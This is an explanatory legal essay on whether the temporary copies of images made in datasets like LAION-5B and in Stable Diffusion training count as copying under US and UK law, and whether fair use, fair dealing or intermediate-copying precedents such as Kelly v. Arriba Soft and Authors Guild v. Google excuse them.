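# Temporary copying of images for machine-learning training under US fair use and UK fair dealing

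## How images are copied during training, and what fair use and fair dealing are

Machine-learning models that recognise or generate images learn from very large numbers of existing images, and a computer cannot process an image without copying it. The law firm Slaughter and May observed in an October 2025 briefing that methods vary, but developers tend to copy the underlying works at some stage of training. A *training copy* is any copy a developer makes while collecting data, preparing it or feeding it to a model. It is also a *temporary copy* if software deletes or overwrites it once it has served its purpose.

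Many training images are in copyright. In both the United States and the United Kingdom, the copyright owner has the exclusive right to copy the work or authorise others to do so, so a developer without a licence needs a defence. The main American defence is fair use, an open-ended test in section 107 of the Copyright Act of 1976 (17 U.S.C. § 107). The nearest British equivalent is fair dealing, which covers only the purposes that Parliament listed in the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 (CDPA). The CDPA has separate exceptions for certain temporary copies and for data analysis in non-commercial research.

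Most US rulings on AI training so far concern text. No UK court has ruled on training copies of any kind. The 2025 judgment in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, did not rule on them. Much of the law on training with images therefore has to be inferred from rules that judges and legislators made for other situations. That inference must start with what the copies are, where they are stored and how long they last.

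### One photograph, from web address to weights

A dataset builder who wants a photograph from a public website starts with its web address and the caption the site's owner attached to it. A program downloads the file into the machine's memory and usually writes it to disk. Formats such as JPEG are compressed, so software has to decode the file into a grid of pixels, with three numbers (red, green and blue) for each pixel, before processing the image. The decoded grid is a second copy, usually several times larger than the file. The software then shrinks or crops the grid to the model's input size, and often saves that smaller version and discards the original.

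Training may start weeks later and on other machines. The training program reads the saved picture from disk, decodes it again and sends the pixels to the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does the arithmetic. In a step called *feature extraction*, a neural network turns each image's pixels into an *embedding*, a shorter list of numbers that describe the content. The model makes a prediction from such numbers, and the program measures the error and adjusts the model's *weights*, the stored numbers that make up the model, to reduce that error. The next batch of pictures then overwrites this one in memory. The saved file stays on disk for another pass, or another model, until somebody deletes it.

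| What exists | Where it sits | How long it typically lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded file | Memory of the downloading machine, usually then its disk | Minutes or hours if the machine only sorts pictures; years if the developer keeps them |
| Decoded full-size pixels | Working memory | Until the software has resized them, often under a second |
| Resized picture | Disk, packed into an archive with thousands of others | As long as the developer keeps the dataset |
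| Pixels loaded for training | Working memory, then GPU memory | Seconds, but again on every pass through the data |
| Numbers computed from the pixels | GPU memory, sometimes disk | One training step, or indefinitely if the developer saves them |
| Adjusted weights | The model file | As long as the model exists |

A training run usually makes some copies of images that last less than a second and others that last for months. Anyone arguing about "temporary copying" therefore has to specify which copies they mean.

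### LAION: download, compare, publish the link

LAION is a German non-profit that builds open datasets for training image models. Its largest early dataset, LAION-5B, pairs 5.85 billion pictures with captions. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues describe how they made it in *LAION-5B* (2022). Slaughter and May report that a Hamburg court held LAION's copying of one photograph lawful under Germany's exception for scientific research.

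They started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted every image tag that had alt-text, the short description that a browser displays or a screen reader speaks when the picture is unavailable. This gave them only addresses and text, so about 300 small rented machines then downloaded the pictures. Each machine worked through a list of 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. The team discarded image-text pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data, along with redundant and potentially malicious files.

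The remaining step was to check whether each caption fitted its picture, and for this LAION used CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns a picture into one list of numbers and a text into another list of the same length, and its training pushes the two lists to point in similar directions when picture and text belong together. The version LAION used takes a picture of 224×224 pixels, which is 150,528 numbers, and returns 512. The measure of fit is the cosine similarity of the image embedding $u$ and the text embedding $v$:

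$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A value of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they have nothing in common. LAION dropped English pairs scoring below 0.28 and other pairs scoring below 0.26. For the earlier LAION-400M dataset, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) chose a cut-off of 0.3 after inspecting results by eye.

The CLIP filter removed nearly nine in ten of some 50 billion pictures. It matters legally whether that figure counts links found or pictures downloaded, and the LAION-5B paper is slightly unclear about this. But CLIP can only score pictures that have been downloaded, and *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an independent study of this kind of filtering, gives 50 billion as the number of pairs left after download and before the CLIP step. The timing is also consistent with 50 billion downloads, since 300 machines at the stated rate would process roughly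 290 to 430 million links a day, or 50 billion in four to six months, and LAION's collection ran from September 2021 to January 2022. LAION therefore copied seven or eight pictures that it later rejected for every one in the published dataset, and it may have copied a photographer's work even if that work does not appear in LAION-5B.

LAION did not publish the pictures themselves, only a table with each picture's address, caption, height, width, similarity score, and two scores estimating whether it was pornographic and whether it had a watermark. In the dataset's standard questionnaire, Schuhmann and colleagues answered the question about whether they had kept the raw data with "We do not save the raw data."

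That answer holds for the filtering stage but not for everything LAION did. Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, lists a 10-terabyte set of the pictures, shrunk to 256×256 and kept "for internal use", and tells outside users to download the images again for licensing reasons. Even in the filtering stage, copies could outlast a single machine's job. In the faster of two arrangements Schuhmann describes, one group of machines downloaded pictures and saved them to an intermediate server, where they stayed until a GPU machine collected them for scoring. After LAION-5B was complete, LAION downloaded all of the selected pictures a second time, which took about a week on ten machines, and spent another week on 32 GPUs computing new embeddings with a larger version of CLIP. These embeddings, 5.85 billion lists of 768 numbers at two bytes a number, took up 9 terabytes, and LAION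 released them to the public. The paper gives no date for the deletion of the second set of pictures.

Publishing links also shifts the copying to the dataset's users. Anyone who wants to train on LAION-5B has to download their own copies of the pictures, and LAION supplies a tool, img2dataset, that can download, resize and store 100 million of them in 20 hours on one ordinary machine. If a photographer takes a picture down, later users will find a dead link, but the removal doesn't affect copies that earlier users have stored.

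This remains the usual arrangement for open data. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the LAION family as the most common basis for open reproductions of CLIP. OpenAI never released CLIP's own training set of about 400 million pairs. LAION now lists its earlier releases as historical in its catalogue, *Open by default*, and directs users to a cleaned successor, Re-LAION-5B, which it still distributes as 5,526,641,167 pairs of text and links.

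### Stable Diffusion: from pixels to latents

Stable Diffusion, first released in 2022, generates pictures from written descriptions. Its developers trained it on subsets of LAION-5B. LAION needed each picture only long enough to score it, but developers of an image generator need access to the pictures throughout training because the generator learns from the pictures' content.

The method comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). A *diffusion model* learns to make pictures by learning to remove random noise from them. Doing this on full-size pixels takes a lot of computation, so Rombach and colleagues first train two networks. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses a picture $x$ into a smaller grid of numbers $z=\mathcal{E}(x)$, called the *latent*, and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns the latent back into a picture. An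 $H\times W$ picture with three colour values per pixel becomes an $H/f\times W/f$ latent with $c$ values per position, where $f$ is the downsampling factor. Rombach and colleagues test several values of $f$ and leave $c$ open. The released model uses $f=8$ and $c=4$, according to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group behind the code.

For a 512×512 picture the arithmetic is:

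- pixels: 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers
- latent: 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers
- ratio: 786,432 ÷ 16,384 = 48

The ratio of colour values to latent values is $3f^2/c$, which is 48 at any picture size. A colour value normally takes one byte and a latent value two or four, so the storage saving is a factor of 24 or 12.

Latents and CLIP embeddings are both numbers computed from an image, but a latent can also be decoded back into a picture. Rombach and colleagues designed the latent space to be "perceptually equivalent" to the picture, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from the latent. The result is close but not exact, and CompVis lists the loss among the model's limitations. LAION's pipeline uses CLIP's 512 numbers only for comparison and has no decoder for them. The argument that feature extraction retains nothing of the photograph is therefore much easier to make about LAION's scoring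 step than about Stable Diffusion's latents.

In each training step the software encodes a batch of pictures, adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the latents, and has the model guess the noise from the noisy latent $z_t$, the noise level $t$ and an encoding $\tau(y)$ of the caption. The quantity it minimises is the average squared error of the guess:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y))\|^2\,\right]$$

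The program adjusts the weights $\theta$ slightly to reduce $L$, then moves to the next step. Each step averages 2,048 errors, one per photograph.

Based on the model card's figures, the pixels and latent of any one photograph would have stayed in GPU memory for about a second. Training took 150,000 GPU-hours on 256 GPUs, or about 24 days, and the listed stages add up to about 1.37 million steps, so a step took around a second and a half. Each GPU processed four pictures at a time. The copies may have stayed somewhat longer in ordinary memory, where loading software usually queues pictures in advance.

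Some pictures were loaded more than once, however. The first model's second stage ran for 194,000 steps on a set of 170 million high-resolution pictures, enough to load each one 2.3 times on average. Its first stage ran for 237,000 steps on the 2.3 billion English pairs, enough to load only about a fifth of them. Repeated passes are the practical reason for keeping pictures on disk, since downloading each file again would be slow and the link might no longer work. The card gives no deletion date for the stored files.

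Deleting the copies would not always remove every trace of the images. CompVis report "some degree of memorization" of pictures that occur more than once in the training data, meaning that the finished model can reproduce them. They took no extra steps to remove duplicates, which were fairly common under LAION's early method because it treated the same picture at two web addresses as two entries. Nothing in CompVis's model card suggests that the weights hold a recoverable version of a photograph that appears only once.

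### The reproduction right, and who must prove an exception

The exclusive right to copy is called the *reproduction right*. In the US, it is the first right listed in section 106 of the Copyright Act. In the UK, section 17 of the CDPA makes copying an act restricted by copyright. For artistic works such as photographs, it defines copying as reproducing the work in any material form, which "includes storing the work in any medium by electronic means". Saving a picture to a server's disk easily meets this definition.

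Infringement in the UK requires copying the whole of a work or a substantial part of it, as the UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* on a 2013 Supreme Court appeal summarises. With text, this can lead to long arguments about extracts. An image pipeline downloads the entire file, so there is little room to dispute that the first copy meets this requirement, though a crop or a latent could be disputed.

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in the pre-publication version of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) that assembling a dataset of copyright works clearly involves the reproduction right, and that "[t]he training process also implicates the right of reproduction". The copyright scholar Eleonora Rosati quotes the latter passage in *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training* (2025) and treats the point as settled on both sides of the Atlantic. The Office advises Congress,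 and its conclusions do not bind the courts.

An *exception* allows someone to do, without permission, something that would otherwise infringe copyright. Under the CDPA, an act covered by the chapter on permitted acts does not infringe copyright, so the user needs no licence and owes no fee. An exception does not by itself release the user from other obligations, such as a contract with the website.

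The copyright owner must first show that the defendant copied the work. The defendant must then prove that the conditions of an exception are met, which Rosati sets out as the general rule in a discussion of EU law. English courts place the burden of proof the same way. In the US, the Supreme Court called fair use an affirmative defence in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), which means that the party relying on it must prove it. A developer that wants credit for deleting training copies quickly will need records that prove it did, since it is the party that knows what its machines stored and when they erased it.

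### An open test and a closed list

Section 107 declares that the fair use of a copyright work is not an infringement, and gives examples of purposes: criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research. The words "such as" introduce them, so a purpose that is missing from the list can still qualify. A court then considers four factors, in this order in the statute:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit educational purposes;
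2. the nature of the copyright work;
3. the amount and substantiality of the portion used, in relation to the work as a whole;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

The statute assigns no weights to the factors and sets no threshold, and a court may consider other matters too, so a defendant can lose on one factor and still win overall. This flexibility means that the text of the statute alone cannot settle whether a particular training run is fair use. Mondaq's *US Copyright Office Issues Part 3 Pre-Publication Report on Generative AI* reports that the Copyright Office concluded that fair use in AI training requires a fact-specific, case-by-case analysis.

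Unlike an American court, a British court first asks whether the defendant's purpose is one of those listed in the CDPA: research for a non-commercial purpose, private study, criticism or review, quotation, reporting current events, caricature, parody or pastiche, or illustration for teaching. If the purpose is not listed, the defence fails, however harmless or useful the copying was. If it is, the court then asks whether the dealing was fair, using factors similar to those in US law, such as how much the defendant took and whether the dealing competes with the owner's sales.

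US and UK law differ most clearly in how they treat commercial motive. In the US, section 107 makes it one consideration within the first factor, so a company training a product for sale can still argue that the rest of the analysis favours it. The UK fair dealing exception for research covers only non-commercial research, so a court would not consider whether the company's copying was fair unless another listed purpose applied.

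Neither the US Copyright Act nor the UK's CDPA mentions AI training. In July 2025, Rosati listed the US among the countries that had adopted no new legislation on the subject, so US courts must decide under section 107 whether unlicensed training is lawful. The CDPA's closest wording is "computational analysis" in section 29A, the data-analysis exception that Parliament added in 2014, eight years before Stable Diffusion was released.

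## Whether a brief copy counts as copying at all

A developer needs a defence only if it has made a copy in the legal sense. Saving a picture to disk makes a copy in both countries. In the UK, holding its pixels in memory also makes a copy, however briefly they stay there. In the US, whether pixels held in memory for a second count as a copy depends partly on which court hears the case.

### Fixation in US law

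The US reproduction right covers reproducing a work "in copies". Section 101 of the Copyright Act, as printed in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, defines copies as material objects in which a work is "fixed" and from which it can be perceived, reproduced or otherwise communicated, directly or with a machine. A work is fixed when its embodiment is stable enough to allow this "for a period of more than transitory duration". Congress did not specify a minimum duration, and two federal appeals courts have read the phrase differently.

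The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, considered whether loading software into random access memory (RAM) counts as copying in *MAI Systems Corp. v. Peak Computer, Inc.* (Brunetti, 1993). Peak serviced computers made by MAI. When a Peak technician switched one on, MAI's operating system loaded from disk into RAM, and the technician could then read the error log. MAI had licensed its customers to load the software, but not outside repair firms. Peak argued that the version in RAM was not fixed. Brunetti, writing for the court, rejected this argument because the technician had been able to read the log, which showed that the program was stable enough to count as fixed, and Peak had offered no specific facts to the contrary. He acknowledged that he had found no earlier case that squarely held loading software into RAM to be copying.

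Mathews (1997) argued in *Misunderstanding RAM* that neither the Act nor its legislative history supported the ruling, and that it made every opening of a program a potential infringement. In 1998 Congress passed an exception for repair work like Peak's. But as Seltzer points out in *Content, Sharing, Copyright*, Congress did not address whether copies in RAM should count as copies, so *MAI*'s holding on that point survived.

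The Second Circuit, which covers New York, considered the question of duration in 2008. Cablevision, a cable company, planned a video recorder that would keep customers' recordings on the company's servers. The system passed every channel through two buffers, whether or not any customer had asked for a recording. One buffer held at most 1.2 seconds of programming and the other at most 0.1 seconds. Television channels and film studios sued. Cablevision had waived fair use, so it needed to show that the buffers held no copies.

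In *Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc* (2008), the Second Circuit held that the data in Cablevision's buffers was not "fixed", and so did not count as a copy. The court read the definition of "fixed" as requiring both that a medium embody the work and that the embodiment last for more than a transitory duration. The buffers met the first requirement because every second of each programme passed through them. They failed the second because no data stayed for more than 1.2 seconds and the system automatically overwrote it after processing. The studios argued that the data lasted long enough for Cablevision to copy from it, but the court said this reading would make the duration requirement meaningless. For the same reason, it rejected the Copyright Office's 2001 suggestion that a work is fixed unless it appears too briefly for anyone to copy, perceive or communicate it.

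The Second Circuit saw no conflict with *MAI*, which it read as holding that loading a program into RAM *can* make a copy, not that it always does. It assumed that MAI's software had stayed in memory for at least several minutes. It also approved a 1994 decision by a Virginia trial court on similar facts, *Advanced Computer Services v. MAI*. The program in that case had run for "minutes or longer", which was enough to make a copy, but the judge thought the result might differ if the user had switched the machine off within seconds.

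That is a fair reading of *MAI*, though not the only one. Brunetti quotes the whole definition once, but in the sentence that states the holding he relies only on the fact that someone could perceive or reproduce the copy, and doesn't mention duration. A photographer suing in California could therefore argue that usable data in RAM is a copy however soon the software erases it. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

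In a third decision, *CoStar v. LoopNet* (2004), users had uploaded a rival company's photographs of commercial property to a listings website. The Fourth Circuit thought that copies made in passing during transmission would not be fixed. Stanford CIS (2008), a law school research centre, describes this as a qualitative reading of the statute, at odds with *MAI*. On this reading, a copy's purpose matters as well as its duration, so data on its way to somebody else is transitory but software that an owner loads for their own use is not. AI developers might do worse under this test than under Cablevision's, because a training program loads pictures to compute with them, not to pass them on.

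### No minimum duration in UK law

British law has no equivalent of the American duration requirement. Under *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, Section 17* (1988), subsection (6), copying includes making copies "which are transient or are incidental to some other use of the work". Cablevision's argument that its buffer copies were too brief to count as copies would therefore have failed under British law, and the company would have needed an exception.

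English judges have applied the rule to very short-lived copies. In *Sony v Ball* (2004), a case about chips that let PlayStation consoles run unauthorised discs, Mr Justice Laddie held that a console's RAM chip was an infringing article while it held the game data. Carpmaels' *Getty v Stability AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes that period as a split second. The Court of Appeal dealt with a similar device in *R v Gilham* (2009) and held that the images a game puts on the screen are copies of the artists' drawings, even though each appears only briefly. When the Supreme Court considered web browsing in 2013, the parties disputed whether an exception covered the copies on a reader's screen and in the browser's cache, so the court did not need to decide whether they were copies.

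The claimant must still show copying of at least a substantial part of the work, and a buffer may hold only a small part of a film at any moment. In a 2011 case about football broadcasts, when the UK was still a member state, the EU's Court of Justice told national courts to consider whether the fragments in memory at the same time together express the author's own intellectual creation. A company buffering a tenth of a second of television could try to rely on that ruling. A developer training on images would find it much harder, since the whole photograph is usually in memory at once.

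EU law is moving the same way on training, although the latest authority is only advisory. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Maciej Szpunar (2026) concluded in November that training a language model on protected works involves acts of reproduction. He also advised the Court of Justice not to answer the questions about training, since nothing showed that Google had trained on the claimant's articles. The Opinion does not bind a British court, and the case concerns text rather than images.

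### The two rules applied to the pipeline

The table applies these rules to an unlicensed photograph at each stage of an ordinary training pipeline. The entries on saved files and the UK entries on memory reflect established law. The US entries on memory are inferred from the decisions above, which concerned repair work, television and web hosting.

| Training copy | United States | United Kingdom |
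|---|---|---|
| File saved to disk, original or resized | A copy | A copy |
| Full-size pixels in working memory, often for under a second | Probably not a copy under *Cartoon Network*; arguably one under *MAI* | A copy |
| Pictures waiting in working memory, for seconds or longer | Probably a copy if they wait for minutes; uncertain if for seconds | A copy |
| Batch on a graphics processor, for about a second | Uncertain, but close to Cablevision's buffers | A copy |

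A saved file counts as a copy even if it is later deleted. Some commenters pointed out to the U.S. Copyright Office that developers may discard their data after training, and the Office replied that this makes no difference to whether they infringed. If LAION's machines wrote a picture to disk, scored it and erased it an hour later, they still made a copy under American law. Cablevision also won on its hard-disk copies, but on the different ground that the customer who pressed "record", not the company, had made them. A developer that runs its own download script cannot rely on that reasoning, because no customer starts the copying.

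Whether the batch on the GPU counts as a copy is less clear. Stable Diffusion's training photographs stayed there for only about a second at a time, which is close to the 1.2 seconds in Cablevision. But the Second Circuit did not set 1.2 seconds as a limit. It called its inquiry "fact-specific" and warned that other factors could change the result. One such factor could be that the developer keeps the file on disk and loads it again on the next pass. The court measured how long each piece of data stayed in a buffer, which suggests that the times from repeated loads are not added together, but the case did not involve repeated loads.

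Pictures can spend longer in the queue that feeds the GPU. PyTorch, a widely used training library, by default has each loading process prepare two batches in advance. Eight such processes would queue sixteen batches, which a GPU would take about 12 seconds to work through at Stable Diffusion's pace. That is ten times as long as Cablevision's buffer but well short of the "minutes or longer" in *Advanced Computer Services*, and the courts in these cases have not settled where between the two the line falls. If the developer instead caches a small dataset in memory for the whole run, the pictures may stay there for days, and the argument from duration fails. The Copyright Office similarly says that the copies in a batch "may persist long enough" to infringe, depending on the model, hardware and software, and it cites *MAI* and *Cartoon Network* as opposing authorities without choosing between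 them.

Whether a brief copy counts as copying makes little difference to most American developers. The US Copyright Office cites the legal scholar Benjamin Sobel, who argues that temporary copies may hardly matter when training involves so many other acts of reproduction. A developer that keeps its dataset on disk needs fair use for those files anyway. The argument that a brief copy is not "fixed" could decide a case only if the developer streamed images from the web into memory, used them within seconds and never saved them. In the UK, even that developer would need an exception, most obviously the one for temporary copies in section 28A.

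### Embeddings and latents

The files and pixels discussed so far are plainly versions of the photograph. The numbers that software computes from them are harder to classify. No court in either country appears to have ruled on whether an embedding or a latent made from a single picture is a copy of it, so what follows is inference.

The case for treating latents as copies is stronger. Under section 101, a copy is an object from which the work can be perceived "with the aid of a machine or device", and Stable Diffusion's decoder, which rebuilds a close likeness of the picture, fits that description. A latent can therefore be a copy even if a person cannot recognise the picture in it. The Copyright Office makes this point with JPEG files, which store a picture as the coefficients of a series of cosine waves. Like a latent, a JPEG loses some detail, yet it is accepted as a copy. American law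 does not require an exact match, because the reproduction right also covers versions that are substantially similar to the original.

A developer could answer that some of the rebuilt picture comes from the decoder, a neural network with its own learned weights, and not from the latent. This is true of fine texture, which the decoder partly fills in from what it learned in training, but it is much less convincing for the photograph's composition. The decoder is the same for every picture, so whatever makes one output a particular harbour at dusk and another a particular face must come mainly from the latent. The copyright scholars A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, whom the Office quotes, argue similarly that a model as a whole is not "a magical portal" that brings in fresh information from elsewhere.

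The closest American ruling is *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2024), in which artists alleged that Stable Diffusion itself contained their works. The judge let the claim proceed "at this juncture", even though the works might exist in the model only as "algorithmic or mathematical representations", but did not decide whether the model held copies. If the artists' theory is sound, it should apply more easily to a latent, which comes from one identified picture, than to weights adjusted on billions of pictures.

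Even if a latent embodies the picture, it must also last long enough to count as a copy under US law. A latent that exists only during one training step may not, and the same is true of the pixels held with it in GPU memory. Developers sometimes compute all the latents once and save them so that later training passes run faster. Those saved latents are fixed, so a developer who deletes the original photographs probably still has copies.

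CLIP embeddings retain much less of a picture than Stable Diffusion's latents do. The version LAION used for filtering keeps one number for every 294 in the picture, compared with one in 48 for the latents. It keeps whatever helps match the picture to a caption, such as the subject and the general style. Copyright does not protect facts about a picture, or its style in the abstract, and a list of 512 numbers used to check a caption looks more like a description than a reproduction.

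People can build decoders for embeddings too, which weakens the argument that an embedding is a one-way summary. OpenAI built one for DALL·E 2, an image generator it announced in 2022, which produced pictures from CLIP image embeddings. Given the embedding of an existing picture, it typically returned a variation with the same subject and style but different details. A variation that shares only the subject and style would not usually be substantially similar in the legal sense, so an embedding is probably not a copy in most cases. That could change for a longer embedding, or if somebody showed that they could recover the photographer's framing and lighting from an embedding. They would have to test this on a photograph that the decoder had not seen in training, since otherwise the decoder might have memorised it.

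A British court would ask whether storing the numbers reproduces the photograph, or a substantial part of it, "in any material form". Those words are broad enough to cover a saved latent, and section 17(6) makes clear that they also cover a short-lived one. Stability AI's 2025 High Court win does not clearly contradict this. As Carpmaels explains, the judge held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an "infringing copy" because they never contained or stored Getty's pictures, and Getty had not disputed that fact. In a case about a latent, the parties would mainly dispute whether it stores the picture.

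A US claimant has a second argument that is unavailable in the UK. US copyright owners also control *derivative works*, which include abridgments, condensations and any other form in which a work is "recast, transformed, or adapted". A compressed latent arguably fits that description, though the claimant would still have to show substantial similarity. The CDPA's right to control adaptations covers literary, dramatic and musical works but not artistic ones, so a photographer suing in the UK would have to prove that the latent or embedding is a reproduction.

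## US law: copying as a step towards a new use

The best precedents for treating training copies as fair use are cases about *intermediate copying*, which means copying a work as a step towards a product that does not show the copy. Since 1992, US appeals courts have excused several kinds of copies that the public never saw, based on the defendant's purpose in making them.

Most of the later cases rely on *transformative use*, meaning a use that has a further purpose or a different character from the original. Pierre Leval, a federal judge, coined the phrase in a 1990 law review article, according to the Association of Research Libraries. The Supreme Court adopted it in *Campbell*, the 1994 case about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", and added that the more transformative a use is, the less its commercial motive matters.

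### Copying software to see how it works

In the early 1990s Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console without a Sega licence, because a licence would have made Sega the only manufacturer of Accolade's games. To find out what the console required, Accolade's engineers bought one and three game cartridges. They translated the machine code on the cartridges into a form people could read, printed it, and loaded modified versions back into a computer to see what happened. They wrote a manual describing the requirements, and Accolade used it to adapt its own games. Accolade's employees said that each finished game contained only 20 to 25 bytes of Sega's code, in a total of at least 500,000 bytes.

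In *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc* (1992), Accolade first argued that copies made along the way cannot infringe if the final product does not. The Ninth Circuit rejected this because the Copyright Act does not distinguish between copies by the stage at which they are made. An AI developer therefore still needs a defence for its training copies, even if its model's output resembles nobody's work.

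The court then accepted Accolade's fair use defence. Copyright does not protect the ideas or functional parts of a program, but nobody could study those parts of Sega's games without translating the code, which meant copying it. If such copying were always unfair, Sega would have a monopoly over things that Congress had chosen not to protect. The court held that this kind of copying is fair use if it is the only way to reach the unprotected elements and the copier has a legitimate reason for wanting them. Accolade had copied entire programs, but the court gave this very little weight because the final use was so limited.

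It also did not matter that Accolade would compete with Sega, because the court distinguished taking over the market for a particular work from merely starting to sell other works of the same kind. That distinction helps the developer of an image generator. But the court also noted no evidence that Accolade had tried to avoid doing its own creative work, and a photographer could argue that a generator's users are trying to avoid doing theirs.

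Eight years later the same court considered repeated copying into memory. Connectix sold the Virtual Game Station, software for playing PlayStation games on an ordinary computer. During development, its engineers copied Sony's BIOS, the program that operates the console, from a chip inside a PlayStation. They loaded it into RAM every time they started their computers. The finished product contained none of Sony's code.

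In *Sony Computer Entertainment Inc. v. Connectix Corp* (2000), Sony argued that many of the copies Connectix's engineers made were unnecessary, since they could have translated the whole program once and worked from that version. The Ninth Circuit replied that the engineers' method had to be necessary, but the number of times they used it did not. They would have made far fewer copies if they had left their computers switched on, and the court refused to let the result depend on that. By analogy, if training on a photograph is fair, a developer that loads it ten times should be in no worse a position than one that loads it once.

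One of the engineers had also downloaded a copy of the BIOS from the internet. The court did not decide whether that download infringed copyright. It found that the copy had played a minimal role, if any, in the product, so damages would be an adequate remedy and a ban on sales was unnecessary. A court can therefore consider how a developer obtained a copy separately from how the developer used it.

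### Kelly v. Arriba Soft: photographs downloaded, shrunk and deleted

The closest precedent on pictures concerns Arriba Soft's early image search engine. Leslie Kelly, a professional photographer, displayed his work on his own website and on other sites he had licensed. Arriba used a *crawler*, a program that searched the web for images and downloaded full-size copies to its server. The software made a small, low-resolution thumbnail from each copy and then deleted the full-size file. Users who entered a search term saw a page of thumbnails.

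In January 1999 Arriba's crawler copied 35 of Kelly's photographs without his permission. When he objected, Arriba removed the thumbnails taken from his own sites and stopped crawling those sites. After he sued, Arriba did the same for the other sites identified in his complaint. Arriba conceded that the thumbnails would infringe his rights unless fair use excused them, and the Ninth Circuit considered that defence in *Kelly v. Arriba Soft Corporation* (2003).

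On the first factor, the purpose of the use, the court accepted that Arriba was a commercial business. But Arriba had not sold Kelly's pictures or used them to advertise itself, and his were among thousands in its database. Kelly argued that the use could not be transformative because Arriba had added nothing to his photographs. The court disagreed because the copies served a different function. Kelly made his photographs for people to look at and enjoy, while the thumbnails helped people find things on the internet. The court contrasted this with converting a music CD to MP3 files, which changes the format but gives the listener the same entertainment. The thumbnails were poor substitutes for the photographs because they lost clarity when enlarged.

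The second factor favoured Kelly only slightly because, although his photographs were creative, he had already published them. The third favoured neither side. Arriba had copied whole pictures, but users needed to see the whole picture to recognise it and decide whether to find out more about it.

The court found for Arriba on the fourth factor, market harm. Kelly used his photographs to attract visitors to his website, where he sold advertising space, books and travel packages. He could also license the photographs to other sites or to a stock photo database. The search engine would send people to his site, and anyone who wanted a clear, full-size picture would have to go there. The court thought this would hold even if other search engines did the same.

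The ruling covers the temporary full-size copies as well as the thumbnails, though the court did not discuss them separately. It described the conduct at issue as "the reproduction of Kelly's images to create the thumbnails" and the use of the thumbnails in the search engine. Arriba could not have created the thumbnails without first downloading the full-size images. *Kelly* therefore supports a claim of fair use by a commercial company that copies entire photographs without permission and keeps them only long enough to make something else from them.

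Kelly v. Arriba Soft gives much less support to the argument that deletion makes copying fair. The judges mentioned the deletion once, when describing how the system worked, and did not rely on it under any of the four factors. Arriba's concession covered only the thumbnails, so the parties had little reason to argue about the downloads. The copying was fair because the search engine served a different function and did not harm Kelly's market.

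The court did not decide whether Arriba also infringed Kelly's copyright by displaying his full-size photographs. When a user clicked on a thumbnail, Arriba's page showed the full-size photograph, which the user's browser fetched from the original website. The Ninth Circuit had held in 2002 that this display was infringing, as the Congressional Research Service recounts. The court withdrew that opinion in 2003 and sent the issue back to the trial court because neither side had asked for a ruling on it.

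### Perfect 10: a harder case for search, and copies in the browser

Google's fair use argument for Image Search was weaker on the facts than the defendant's in *Kelly*. Perfect 10 sold subscriptions to photographs of nude models. Other websites republished some of the photographs without permission, and Google stored thumbnails of these copies and showed them in search results. Perfect 10 also had a licensee that sold reduced-size versions for mobile phones, which a free thumbnail might replace. Google could earn advertising revenue when its users visited the sites that had republished the photographs without permission. The trial judge thought these differences distinguished the case from *Kelly* and ordered Google to stop displaying the thumbnails.

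In *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2007), the Ninth Circuit lifted that order. It called Google's use "highly transformative" because a search engine turns a picture into "a pointer directing a user to a source of information". The trial judge had not found that anyone had downloaded a thumbnail to a phone, so the harm to that market was hypothetical. The ruling was preliminary. It held that Google was *likely* to succeed on fair use, and evidence of lost phone sales might have changed the outcome.

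The court also ruled on the copies of pictures that a browser automatically stores in a cache when someone views a web page. Perfect 10 argued that users who opened the pirated pages were infringing its copyright in this way. The court assumed that such copying could infringe, but held that it was probably fair use because a cache copies no more than it needs to, helps people use the internet and has a minimal effect on the owner's market. This ruling addresses automatic, full-size copies more directly than anything in *Kelly*. It applies less directly to AI training, because the cached copies were by-products of individuals' browsing, which the trial judge had described as noncommercial. A company that downloads billions of pictures to build a product would also have to justify the product.

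### Google Books: whole copies that Google kept

For its Google Books project, Google scanned more than 20 million books from research libraries, many of them in copyright, and extracted the text to build a search index. It kept the scans, partly so that it could extract the text again as the technology improved. Users could search for a term and see which books contained it, how often it appeared, and up to three "snippets" from each book, usually an eighth of a page each. Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten. Researchers employed by the authors who sued spent weeks trying to piece books together from snippets, but recovered less than 16% of any book, in scattered fragments.

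In *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc* (2015), the Second Circuit held that both the scanning and the snippets were fair use. Leval, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that Google had copied the books to provide information about them, and that a search engine could not do this reliably without copying every word. On the third factor, he gave less weight to how much Google had copied than to how much it let the public see. Google's profit motive did not outweigh these points.

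Two parts of the opinion are especially useful to AI developers. First, the court counted the "ngrams" tool in Google's favour. The tool reports how often a word or phrase appeared in books over the centuries and shows no passages from them. Second, the court held that an author has no exclusive right to supply this kind of information about a book, so the authors could not complain that Google had taken a licensing market from them. A company that computes only whether a caption fits a photograph could make the same argument.

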